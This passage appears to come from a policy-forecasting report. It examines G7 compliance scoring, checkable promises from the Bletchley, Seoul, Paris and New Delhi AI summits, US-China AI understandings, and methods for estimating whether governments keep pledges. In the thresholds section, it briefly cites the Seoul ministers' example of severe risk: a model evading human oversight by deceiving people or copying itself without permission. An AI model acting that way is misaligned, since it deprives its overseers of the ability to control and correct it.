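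Australia has some of the conditions for success, including its 2024 work on guardrails and a party in the Senate that already wants a regulator. But it plans to create a new body with new powers, which usually takes longer than adding a clause to an existing bill. If Australia took 17 months from the September 2026 disclosure, as Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the law would pass in February 2028, close to the next federal election. A bill in the first half of 2027 would be good evidence that the commitment has survived the decline in press coverage.

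## How G7 promises are scored, and what the scores are worth

Governments also make promises to each other at summits, and some of the longest records of how well they keep them come from the G7. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Since 1996 the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has scored how well members carried out promises from the previous summit. Recent scores are high, and those for AI promises are even higher. The research group's director argues in Kirton (2025), *G7 AI Governance*, that what leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". But the scores, which are given as percentages, are not probabilities, and almost none of the promises behind them concern AI safety.

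### From a summit text to a percentage

Analysts start by searching the summit documents for commitments. According to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a commitment must be specific, measurable and about the future, and it must bind the members themselves. Statements that use "will", "agree" or "pledge" usually qualify, while those that use "welcome" or "note" do not. A promise to continue an existing policy also counts, and analysts average these easier promises together with promises of change.

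Analysts usually count a sentence with several goals or tools as several commitments. They found 148 in the documents from the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, including 47 in the leaders' statement on AI. The group chose 20 of the 148 to score. It looks mainly for importance and a balance of subjects, but may also consider whether members can comply within a year and whether information is available. The last two criteria are practical, but they favor promises that governments can act on quickly and in public.

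Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. Analysts average the scores and convert the result into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100.

An average score of +0.50 becomes (0.50 + 1) / 2, or 75 percent. This percentage is not the share of promises that members kept. For example, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives Japan a score of 65 percent. Japan fully complied with seven of the 20 commitments (35 percent) and at least partially complied with 19 (95 percent). A forecaster who took 65 percent as the chance that Japan keeps a promise would be off by 30 percentage points under either standard.

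The same applies to the summit as a whole. The eight members received 160 scores across the 20 commitments: 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. The average is +0.61, or 80 percent. Members fully complied in 66 percent of cases and at least partially complied in 94 percent. The 94 percent is comparable to the 59 percent for election pledges in the 12-country study. Governments are unlikely to take summit texts so much more seriously than their own manifestos, so the difference probably comes from what was promised and how it was scored.

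### One AI promise from Kananaskis

At Kananaskis, the leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized businesses, including support for access to computing power. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's innovation department, lists a measure that matches this promise: $174 million over three years for programs that help businesses adopt AI. The Research Group gave Canada +1.

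Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026) covers the period up to December 28, 2025. By then Canada, Italy, Britain and the EU had scored +1 and the other four members 0, for an average of +0.50, which converts to 75 percent. By June 2026 France and Germany had also reached +1, while Japan and the United States still had 0. That raised the average to +0.75, or 88 percent after rounding.

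The promise was to "sustain" investment, so a government that already had a suitable program could comply by keeping it. Canada's $174 million is actual funding for businesses, but the score doesn't show whether Canada would have spent less without the summit.

### The results for AI and digital technology

Six of the 20 commitments concerned digital technology. Two were about AI, three about quantum technology, and one about closing digital divides between countries. The table shows how each member scored. The percentages for the six digital commitments are calculated from the individual scores.

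| Member | AI for smaller businesses | AI for energy systems | Six digital commitments | All 20 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | 100 percent | 93 percent |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | 100 percent | 95 percent |
| France | +1 | +1 | 92 percent | 73 percent |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | 92 percent | 78 percent |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | 92 percent | 78 percent |
| Britain | +1 | 0 | 92 percent | 90 percent |
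| United States | 0 | +1 | 83 percent | 73 percent |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| Average | 88 percent | 88 percent | 91 percent | 80 percent |

No member received −1 on any of the six commitments. The digital average of 91 percent is well above the summit's 80 percent and the G7's all-time average of 78 percent.

The 80 percent score is low by recent standards. The five summits before Kananaskis scored between 90 and 96 percent, according to Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. Their report also shows how a change of government can affect a score. The United States was the only member whose score fell between December 2024 and May 2025, from 95 percent under Biden to 75 percent under Trump.

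#### A digital average that doesn't add up

*G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (Scott, 2026), a chapter in the background book for the 2026 summit in Évian, France, puts the digital average much lower, at 74 percent, based on 22 scored commitments. But it also reports scores of 100 percent for 2000, 97 for 2023, 94 for 2024 and 75 for 2018, and says the lowest was 72 percent, for 2019.

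These figures can't all be right. Even if each of the other four years contributed only one commitment and the remaining 18 all came from 2019, the average would be 75.5 percent. The true minimum is higher, because the group scores only about 20 commitments per summit across all subjects. Scott may have left out an older year with a poor result, or the average may be wrong. The mean of her averages for the eight current members is 77 percent, though Russia, a member from 1998 to 2013, could have lowered the overall figure.

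Her figure of 83 percent for the 2025 digital commitments does match the interim scores, and the score rose to 91 percent by June. But another chapter of *G7 France: The Évian Summit* (2026) lists the commitment on AI for energy at 88 percent in December, while the interim report gave it 81 percent, so forecasters should use the score tables rather than the summaries.

For AI alone, Kirton reports an average of 92 percent, but from only four commitments between 2018 and 2023. In these, the leaders promised to support worker retraining, share AI research, rally partners around a common approach to AI, and have ministers set up talks on generative AI. Including the three commitments scored since then, one from 2024 and two from 2025, the average is about 91 percent. None of the seven required a government to impose a safety duty on an AI developer.

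### What goes with higher scores

Researchers connected to the group have looked for features of a promise that raise compliance. In the largest of these studies, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analyzed 5,407 scores on 277 commitments made between 2008 and 2018. The G20 includes the G7 members and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, and its average compliance score is 71 percent.

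Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*, and Pirzada (2026), in the Évian book, also cover climate promises. The table compares their results.

| Feature of the promise | G20, all subjects | G20, climate | G7, climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 points lower | Higher with a deadline of six months or less | 76 percent with a deadline |
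| Strongly binding words | 12 points higher | 77 percent, against 67 | 75 percent, against 72 |
| Ministers met on the same subject | 4 points higher | Higher | – |
| Names the UN climate convention | – | 85 percent, 10 points higher | 79 percent |

The results on deadlines conflict. A deadline gives officials a reason to act, but it also makes failure easier to see. Kirton and Rapson accept that leaders may want deadlines even if they lower scores. The G7's 2024 promise to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year had both a sum and a deadline, and all eight members received +1.

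The result for promises that name a body depends on which promises researchers count. When Kirton and colleagues also included G20 promises that mention agreements, meetings and funds under the climate convention, the average fell from 85 to 68 percent. Kirton and Rapson did not test the effect of money, and two G7 climate promises about finance give mixed evidence. One from 2010 on paying for forest protection scored 44 percent, and one from 2015 on attracting private money scored 88 percent.

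These effects are weak predictors of how a single promise will score. Kirton and Rapson's model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Their results are probably also less certain than they look, because the 5,407 scores cover just 277 promises and members' scores on the same promise tend to be correlated. Kirton and Rapson mention no adjustment for this.

Differences between members are larger than any effect in the table. In the G20 data, Britain and the EU averaged 85 percent and Saudi Arabia averaged 56. A forecaster will usually learn more from which government made a promise than from whether ministers met about it.

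### Promises that ask for little

The best-known objection to high compliance figures is that states often comply because they agree only to what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), before most of these scores existed. They thought an agreement should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

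A more useful promise can get a lower score. Suppose a government would spend $100 million a year on AI for small businesses without any summit. If it promises to sustain that spending and does so, it gets +1, even though the summit changed nothing. If it instead promises $150 million and spends $130 million, it might get only 0, although the promise may have added $30 million.

Downs and his coauthors also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. The more an agreement requires of a state, the more the state can gain by cheating while others comply. A high compliance rate for shallow agreements therefore can't show that deep ones would work without penalties. With AI, a country that helps its businesses adopt the technology gains even if no other country does the same. But if it makes developers test their models before release, it may lose investment or access to new models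 if other countries don't do the same, as British ministers fear.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had defended the opposing "managerial" view in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states generally intend to keep their agreements, partly because they helped to write them and partly because reconsidering every rule would take a lot of time and effort. In their view, states usually fail because the wording is unclear, they lack money or skills, or change takes time. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting and practical help, and considered sanctions seldom useful.

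The managerial view fits some of the AI record, including the tasks that understaffed American agencies missed under Trump's first orders. It fits Britain's failure to pass an AI law less well, since the main obstacle there seems to have been fear of how American companies would react. The view is more convincing for promises that governments want to keep but find difficult than for those that would put a country at a disadvantage if kept. Most of the important promises on frontier AI are of the second kind.

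#### Whether ambitious promises score worse

The Research Group has tried to test whether ambitious promises have lower compliance. Its coding manual classes a promise as ambitious if it uses a verb, such as "adopt" or "implement", that commits members to do more than before, and as unambitious if the verb is "continue", "support" or "sustain". In the interim Kananaskis results, the group reports 78 percent compliance for the 12 ambitious promises and 35 percent for the other eight, which it calls a paradox.

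The 35 percent figure is wrong for this comparison because the method first halves the scores of unambitious promises. Their actual average was about 70 percent. An eight-point gap between two small groups is weak evidence, but it goes against the idea that ambitious promises fare worse.

It doesn't answer Downs and his coauthors, however, because a promise with a strong verb isn't necessarily deep. "Promote" counts as ambitious, but a government that already promotes investment in quantum technology can comply without changing its policy. To measure depth, researchers would have to estimate what each government would have done without the summit. They could compare its plans and budgets before and after, or look at similar countries outside the G7.

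Changes over time give the objection some support. By the manual's count, 93 percent of commitments at the first summit in 1975 were ambitious, compared with 60 percent of those scored from Kananaskis. Meanwhile, according to Kirton (2026), *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, compliance rose from an average of 43 to 67 percent in each seven-year period between 1975 and 1995 to at least 80 percent at every summit from 2020 to 2025. But analysts scored only two or three commitments in a typical early year, so the rise could have other causes.

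### How lenient the scoring is

Generous scoring can make it look as though governments kept even a deep promise. Under the scoring manual, a government that fulfills a commitment by chance can still count as complying, since analysts don't have to show that the summit caused the action, though elsewhere the manual calls for "conscious new or altered effort". Analysts may also count renewed support for old programs as "promoting" something.

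In the Kananaskis chapter on jobs in quantum technology, for example, a member earned +1 only if it helped both women and communities left behind by globalization, took at least three strong actions, and supported at least three of four kinds of skills or training. But the first item of evidence for Canada is $656,053 for a project on inclusive workplaces for women with episodic disabilities, which has no obvious connection to quantum technology. A strict coder would have left it out, though Canada's full score does not depend on that item alone.

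The group can cite several safeguards against leniency. Analysts publish their thresholds and evidence, invite corrections, and can change a score in light of new material. They are volunteers, and the reports receive no direct funding. They must give −1 if they find no evidence after a full search, which may even be too harsh on governments that work quietly. Some promises do score low, such as the Kananaskis promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which received 31 percent and had no member fully comply.

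These safeguards make the scores useful for comparing members or summits, but they are less effective against leniency that affects every score. If the rules accept loosely related actions, outsiders can see the problem in the published evidence, but the average score stays too high until someone rescores the promises. A fair test would have outside researchers rescore a sample of promises, counting only actions that match the promise's wording and began after the summit.

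### Using a G7 score as a base rate for AI safety

The G7's AI promises have moved away from safety. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) likewise found that the statement was mainly about growth and mostly left out the governance of leading AI models. In June 2026 the leaders met the heads of major AI companies at Évian. Ten of the leaders' 172 commitments concerned children's safety online, but none dealt with AI in general.

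The Research Group has also not scored the promises closest to AI safety. None of the eight risk-related AI commitments from 2025 was among the 20 it selected. In 2024, leaders promised closer coordination between their AI institutes on managing risks, but the group scored a promise about equal opportunities at work instead.

The high AI scores are therefore a reasonable base rate only for promises like those the group has scored. If G7 leaders again promise to support AI adoption, a forecaster can put the chance that a given member will at least partially comply, by the group's standards, above 90 percent. Full compliance is less likely. On the six digital commitments from Kananaskis, members fully complied in 39 of 48 cases, or 81 percent.

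A joint promise to share test methods or coordinate safety institutes is a harder case. It requires little, and ministers can keep it through ordinary cooperation, so a high forecast may be justified if any relevant activity counts. The forecast should be much lower if the question asks for a particular product, such as a shared testing standard by a fixed date, because a member can get +1 from the group without producing it.

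When a government promises to impose new legal duties on AI developers, the G7 scores don't justify putting the chance that it will do so above 56 percent, the base rate for election promises of change. Even that rate is probably too high for a promise in a summit text. Only a step by the government itself, such as introducing a bill, would justify a higher forecast.

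## What governments promised at the AI summits, and what followed

Governments made most of their joint promises on AI safety outside the G7, at a series of summits in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The official texts contain about ten promises specific enough to check. By December 2026, governments had fully kept seven, partly kept two and broken one. Half of these ratings are open to dispute, and several of the kept promises were easy to keep.

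### Ten promises from four summits

The table lists government promises to do things outsiders could observe. It leaves out promises that would be almost impossible to break, such as the Seoul ministers' plan to share test datasets "as appropriate", and things governments had already done when they announced them, such as launching Britain's AI Safety Institute. An asterisk marks a rating that a reasonable coder could dispute.

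| Summit | Promise | Deadline | Responsible | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Publish a scientific report on frontier AI | Before the next summit | Yoshua Bengio, with a British secretariat | Interim report in May 2024, full report in early 2025 | Kept* |
| Bletchley | Meet again | 2024 | South Korea, as host | Seoul summit in May 2024 | Kept |
| Bletchley | Build a British process for testing new models | In time for models released in 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | Institute tested a model before release in 2024 | Kept |
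| Bletchley | See that frontier models are tested "before and after" release | None | Each government | Testing before release in Britain and the United States, if companies agree | Partly kept* |
| Bletchley | Return to a list of more ambitious policies | The next two summits | South Korea and France, as hosts | Risk thresholds discussed in Seoul, none of the list in the Paris statement | Partly kept* |
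| Seoul | Publish the full scientific report | Before the Paris summit | Bengio, with a British secretariat | Published shortly before the summit | Kept |
| Seoul | Develop an international network of safety institutes | None | None | First meeting in November 2024 | Kept |
| Seoul | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit | None | No thresholds in the Paris statement | Not kept* |
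| Paris | Start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI | None | United Nations | General Assembly set up both in August 2025 | Kept |
| Paris | Observatory on AI's use of energy | April 2025 | International Energy Agency | Opened in April 2025 | Kept* |

New Delhi has no row because the governments there promised nothing that anyone could check.

### The scientific report

The clearest success is the document now called the International AI Safety Report. Thirty governments, counting the European Union as one, agreed at Bletchley to support it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) named Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, as chair, promised that Britain would provide a secretariat, and set the next summit as the deadline.

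Bengio's team met that deadline only with an interim report, published in May 2024 in time for Seoul, and presented the full report in Paris in February 2025 (UK government, 2025). The table lists the first promise as kept because the interim report was a complete publication on the promised subject. A strict coder would call the promise partly kept, since "interim" means that the team did not consider the work finished. The Seoul ministers' promise is easier to rate, because they looked forward to a final version before the Paris summit and the UK government released it in time. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

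The report's design made it easy to deliver. It was to summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations, so the 30 governments never had to agree on what to do about the risks. Their representatives could advise on the content but did not control it. AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that the British institute coordinated the work. The project therefore did not depend on staff from 30 governments. When Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, who had started the project, lost power in July 2024, between the interim and full reports, Labour kept the secretariat running.

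The same design limits the value of the kept promise, because none of the governments that agreed to a report on the risks of frontier AI agreed to act on its findings.

### Testing before release

On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies to discuss testing. China was not part of this session. The UK government published two accounts of the result. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before their release. Its separate statement on the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Forecasters should use the more cautious text, just as they should prefer a signed statement to a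 press release.

Britain's part was more specific. Its institute's first milestone was to build a testing process in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The institute's parent department employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

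The promise by all 11 participants is harder to rate. They accepted a growing role in seeing that models "developed within their countries" undergo outside tests. Most had little to do because they have few or no frontier developers. A lenient coder could say that the governments to which the promise mainly applied kept it, because the British and American institutes do test models before release.

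"Partly kept" seems fairer because both institutes still depend on companies' goodwill, as the 17-day interruption of British access in September 2026 showed. At the time of the summit, seven leading developers had offered to let the British institute test their next models, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. The governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used, but only when this was safe and appropriate, so they could choose to share nothing.

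### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). This is a very weak promise, with no date, budget or lead country. The Seoul Declaration, also from the summit, has similar wording about "nurturing networks" between institutes (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

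But the network held its first meeting six months later, in San Francisco. Kenya joined at the start, although it had not signed the statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but were represented only through the EU.

Governments probably kept this promise because they already had people to carry it out. Several countries had just founded institutes whose staff needed partners to develop new testing methods, and meeting those partners required no law and little money. Governments had also promised only to create a network, and a question about how much the network achieves would be much harder to answer.

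### Thresholds for severe risk

The one promise the Seoul ministers failed to keep was their most ambitious. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU had planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Their two examples of severe risk were a model helping terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

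The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to develop them. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". A coder would most likely rate the promise "not kept", but the ministers had promised proposals "for consideration", and officials could have exchanged these in private without any reaching the final text. If so, a lenient coder could call the promise partly kept.

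The promise was hard to keep for several reasons. The ministers did not assign the work to anyone, whereas the scientific report mentioned in the same statement had a chair and a secretariat. They also planned to involve companies, civil society and academics, which someone would have had to organize. Keeping the promise also required governments to agree on how much risk was too much, which is a political decision as well as a technical one.

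By working on their own commitments, AI companies may also have eased the pressure on governments to carry out theirs. The day before the ministers signed, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish their own frameworks for measuring severe risks. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set thresholds at which risks became severe (UK government).

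The agenda had changed too. France called its meeting an "action" summit and gave it six priorities, including access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. Safety appeared in one of the six, in a list of qualities that AI should have.

Participants at Bletchley also agreed to take up a longer list of ideas again in South Korea and France, with a similar result. Some had suggested turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Others wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, or governments to test models early in training. Participants also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. This promise counts as partly kept because the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds is related to the idea of requiring proof of safety once a model reaches a certain level of capability. But the only record of the promise is the host's summary, and governments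 may have discussed the other ideas in private, so the rating could reasonably be higher or lower.

### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, ThePrint reported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

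Sources disagree on how many governments signed the Paris statement. The list published with it has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action counted 61 countries, perhaps because some signed later. The published list includes 22 of the 28 signatories of the Seoul ministerial statement. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China attended the Seoul talks without signing the ministers' statement, but signed in Paris.

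The refusals did not formally cancel anything, because no government had promised at Bletchley or Seoul to sign later declarations. They also can't explain the missing thresholds, since the proposals were due before the summit. Britain kept running the report's secretariat, and both countries kept testing models. A refusal to sign a broad declaration is therefore weak evidence that a government will stop work it already funds.

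The refusals made it less likely that anyone would revive the thresholds. The two countries that refused had the most experience of testing frontier models, and most of the companies that would have to respect the thresholds are American. The remaining signatories could have agreed on numbers but would have struggled to apply them.

### What Paris and New Delhi added

Governments also made promises at the Paris summit, but none concerned the safety of frontier models. The signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel under the United Nations. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025, but the summit deserves little credit because governments had already promised them in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

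They also welcomed an observatory on AI's use of energy. The head of the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly wealthy governments, announced that the observatory would open on April 10, 2025, and it did. This rating is doubtful because the promise came from the agency more than from the governments.

Other Paris initiatives existed as soon as leaders announced them. France and two UN agencies launched a coalition on AI's environmental effects with 91 partners, only ten of them countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Founding members had also already launched a platform for "public interest AI". A coder can record that these bodies were founded, but their founders set no later targets to check.

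In the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the item closest to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The endorsing governments "recognize" its development but do not promise to fund, contribute to or use it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

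The United States, Britain and China all endorsed this declaration. The return of the United States and Britain is weak evidence of renewed support for joint work on AI safety, because the declaration doesn't require them to do anything. Over the four summits, the number of checkable promises fell from five to three, then two, then none, while the number of governments and organizations endorsing the main text grew from 29 at Bletchley to 92 in New Delhi.

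### Understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, have also made promises to each other, but their first attempt at formal talks did not last. They recognized the need for talks in November 2023 and held them in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the delegations were mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China also seems to have treated the talks partly as a way to stabilize the wider relationship, whereas American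 officials saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A pledge researcher would record the promise to hold talks as kept, but a forecaster who had predicted a lasting dialogue would have been wrong. A more concrete understanding came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

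In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks between their governments on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported analyst Paul Triolo's prediction that a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but no major problems. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two sides met in September, so they kept the May promise within about four months.

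#### What the two governments wrote down in September

Xi then visited Washington. The two governments published separate lists of results instead of signing a common text. The lists agree on the main points about AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments' accounts differ in details that could matter to a forecaster. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "by November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term,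 but the Chinese list still refers to AI. Because the accounts differ even on the name, forecasters should not rely on one side's account of anything more important.

Neither list defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether China accepted that definition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This doesn't rule out a telephone line between officials, but it makes joint rules unlikely.

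*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. That remains accurate even though both governments later published lists of results, because such lists are easier to abandon than a signed agreement.

#### What leaders reported orally in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI "under human control", and that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The report does not mention the incident channel, a new round of the dialogue or military decisions.

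BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Neither report lists the guardrails. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

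| Understanding | Source | State of play in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next exchange in the AI dialogue | Both governments' September lists | Leaders discussed AI on November 19; Xinhua's account mentions no separate round |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September lists | Open; no date and no definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China's September list | Open; due "as soon as possible" |
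| "Guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks and press reports | No published content |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks | No published text |

None of these five can yet be rated as kept or broken. The November exchange had a firm date, but a lenient coder might count the presidents' conversation, while a strict one would require a meeting of the officials who run the dialogue. A better question would have specified who had to meet. For the incident channel, a forecaster could ask whether both governments will name a contact point by a specified date.

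The reported agreement on military decisions would be hard to check even if the two leaders signed it. Armed forces do not let foreign observers watch how they choose targets, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on. The Lima understanding has the same weakness, although it covers only one, much rarer decision.

### Date, money or a responsible body

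The ten promises from the multilateral summits allow a rough test of how the promises governments kept differ from the ones they didn't. Whether a promise has a date is one simple measure of how specific it is. "Responsible body" means the texts, or the plans for the next summit, pointed to a person, organization or host country to do the work. "Paid for" means one government covered most of the cost.

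| Feature | Fully kept with it | Fully kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| Responsible body | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| Paid for by one government | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

Deadlines made almost no difference. The thresholds failed despite having a deadline and a fairly specific product, and the network succeeded without either. It seems more useful to have a body responsible for the work and a government paying for it, as the scientific report did.

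But these differences could easily be due to chance. If the seven kept promises were scattered at random among the ten, at least six of them would fall among the seven with a responsible body about 18 percent of the time. All four promises with a paying government would be kept about 17 percent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 percent before they take a pattern seriously.

The results also depend on disputed ratings. A strict coder would downgrade the first scientific report to partly kept, rate the promise to return to ambitious policies as broken, and drop the energy observatory because no government promised it. That leaves five of nine promises fully kept. The number fully kept among promises with a responsible body then falls to four of six, compared with one of three among those without. A very lenient coder could rate nine of ten as fully kept and only the thresholds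 as partly kept. Whoever codes the features also already knows the outcomes, and may look harder for a responsible body behind a promise that succeeded.

The cases are also less independent than they appear. Two of the four paid-for promises concern the same report, and Britain under Sunak made or financed three of the four, so one government's enthusiasm for AI safety could explain most of the results in that column.

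The difficulty of the task may explain the results better than any of the three features. A single organization could write the report, host the next summit, build a testing process or open an observatory without waiting for others to agree. Such tasks are also the easiest to assign and fund. Setting the thresholds required dozens of governments to accept a common limit that would restrict powerful companies. Even a chair with a good secretariat might only have produced a proposal that nobody adopted. This explanation is close to the argument that governments mostly keep shallow promises.

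To separate these explanations, researchers would need easy promises without a responsible body and hard promises with one. The network is the only clear example of the first kind, and the summits have produced no clear example of the second. Even to compare promises with and without a responsible body, regardless of difficulty, researchers would need about 13 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, assuming governments carry out 86 percent of promises with such a body and 33 percent of those without. At the average rate so far, governments would need at least six more summits to make that many checkable promises.

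## Turning the evidence into a probability

Forecasters can combine most of what political scientists have learned about promises into a single number, as long as they write down each step so that others can check it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer.
2. Choose a base rate from comparable promises.
3. Adjust it for the features of the case.
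4. Allow for the time left before the deadline.
5. Record the forecast with its reasons, and score it when the outcome is clear.

"Will Britain regulate AI?" is a poor question because almost any outcome could count as a yes. A better question is whether, on the day of the next British general election, a law in force will oblige at least one developer of frontier AI to test its models, disclose safety information or report incidents. The forecaster should decide awkward cases in advance. Regulations that ministers make under an existing act would count, but an unused power to make them would not. Because the law must be in force on election day, a duty that ministers create and then revoke before the election would not count either.

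### Choosing and adjusting a base rate

A narrow group of past promises resembles the case being forecast more closely than a broad one, but it contains fewer governments and is often older. The British rate of 86 percent comes from five governments. Duval (2018), in *Les promesses électorales*, a doctoral thesis on Canadian election promises, cites an almost identical figure, 85.4 percent, for 1974–1997. The 12-country rate of 56 percent for promises of change covers many more governments but mixes coalitions with single-party governments. A forecaster who can't choose between two base rates can run the calculation with both and report the range.

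The study of Austrian coalitions by Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik shows how to adjust a starting figure with odds ratios.

| Pledge | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the helpful features | 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.59 | 37 percent |
| Party runs the ministry | 0.59 × 1.61 = 0.95 | 49 percent |
| Party runs the ministry, and the coalition agreement includes the pledge | 0.95 × 1.97 = 1.87 | 65 percent |

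The calculation has to start from 37 percent, the rate for a pledge without any of the advantages. The average for all the Austrian pledges, 48 percent, already includes much of the benefit of those advantages, because about half of the pledges were in a coalition agreement. Starting from 48 percent and applying both ratios would give 74 percent, which is 9 points too high.

Even the correct result has a 95 percent range of roughly 55 to 74 percent, based on the published test statistics and assuming that the errors in the two ratios are independent and the 37 percent is exactly right. The full model classified 68 percent of the pledges correctly, while a forecaster who always guessed "not fulfilled" would have been right 52 percent of the time. Knowing these features helps, but the model leaves out much of what determines whether a pledge is fulfilled.

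Multiplying ratios can also mislead when the factors overlap. Schermann and Ennser-Jedenastik ran their model with and without the coalition agreement. Leaving it out barely changed the ratio for running the ministry (from 1.61 to 1.66), so a forecaster can reasonably multiply that ratio by the one for the agreement. But the ratio for pledges that both partners had made rose from 1.14 to 1.38, so that factor overlaps with the agreement.

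Ratios from one country may not hold in another. Using the more cautious ratio of 1.25 for running the ministry lowers the same pledge's chance of being carried out from 65 to 59 percent.

The ratios also measure association, not causation. A forecaster can use the 1.97 as it stands, but cannot infer from it what effect adding a pledge to an agreement would have.

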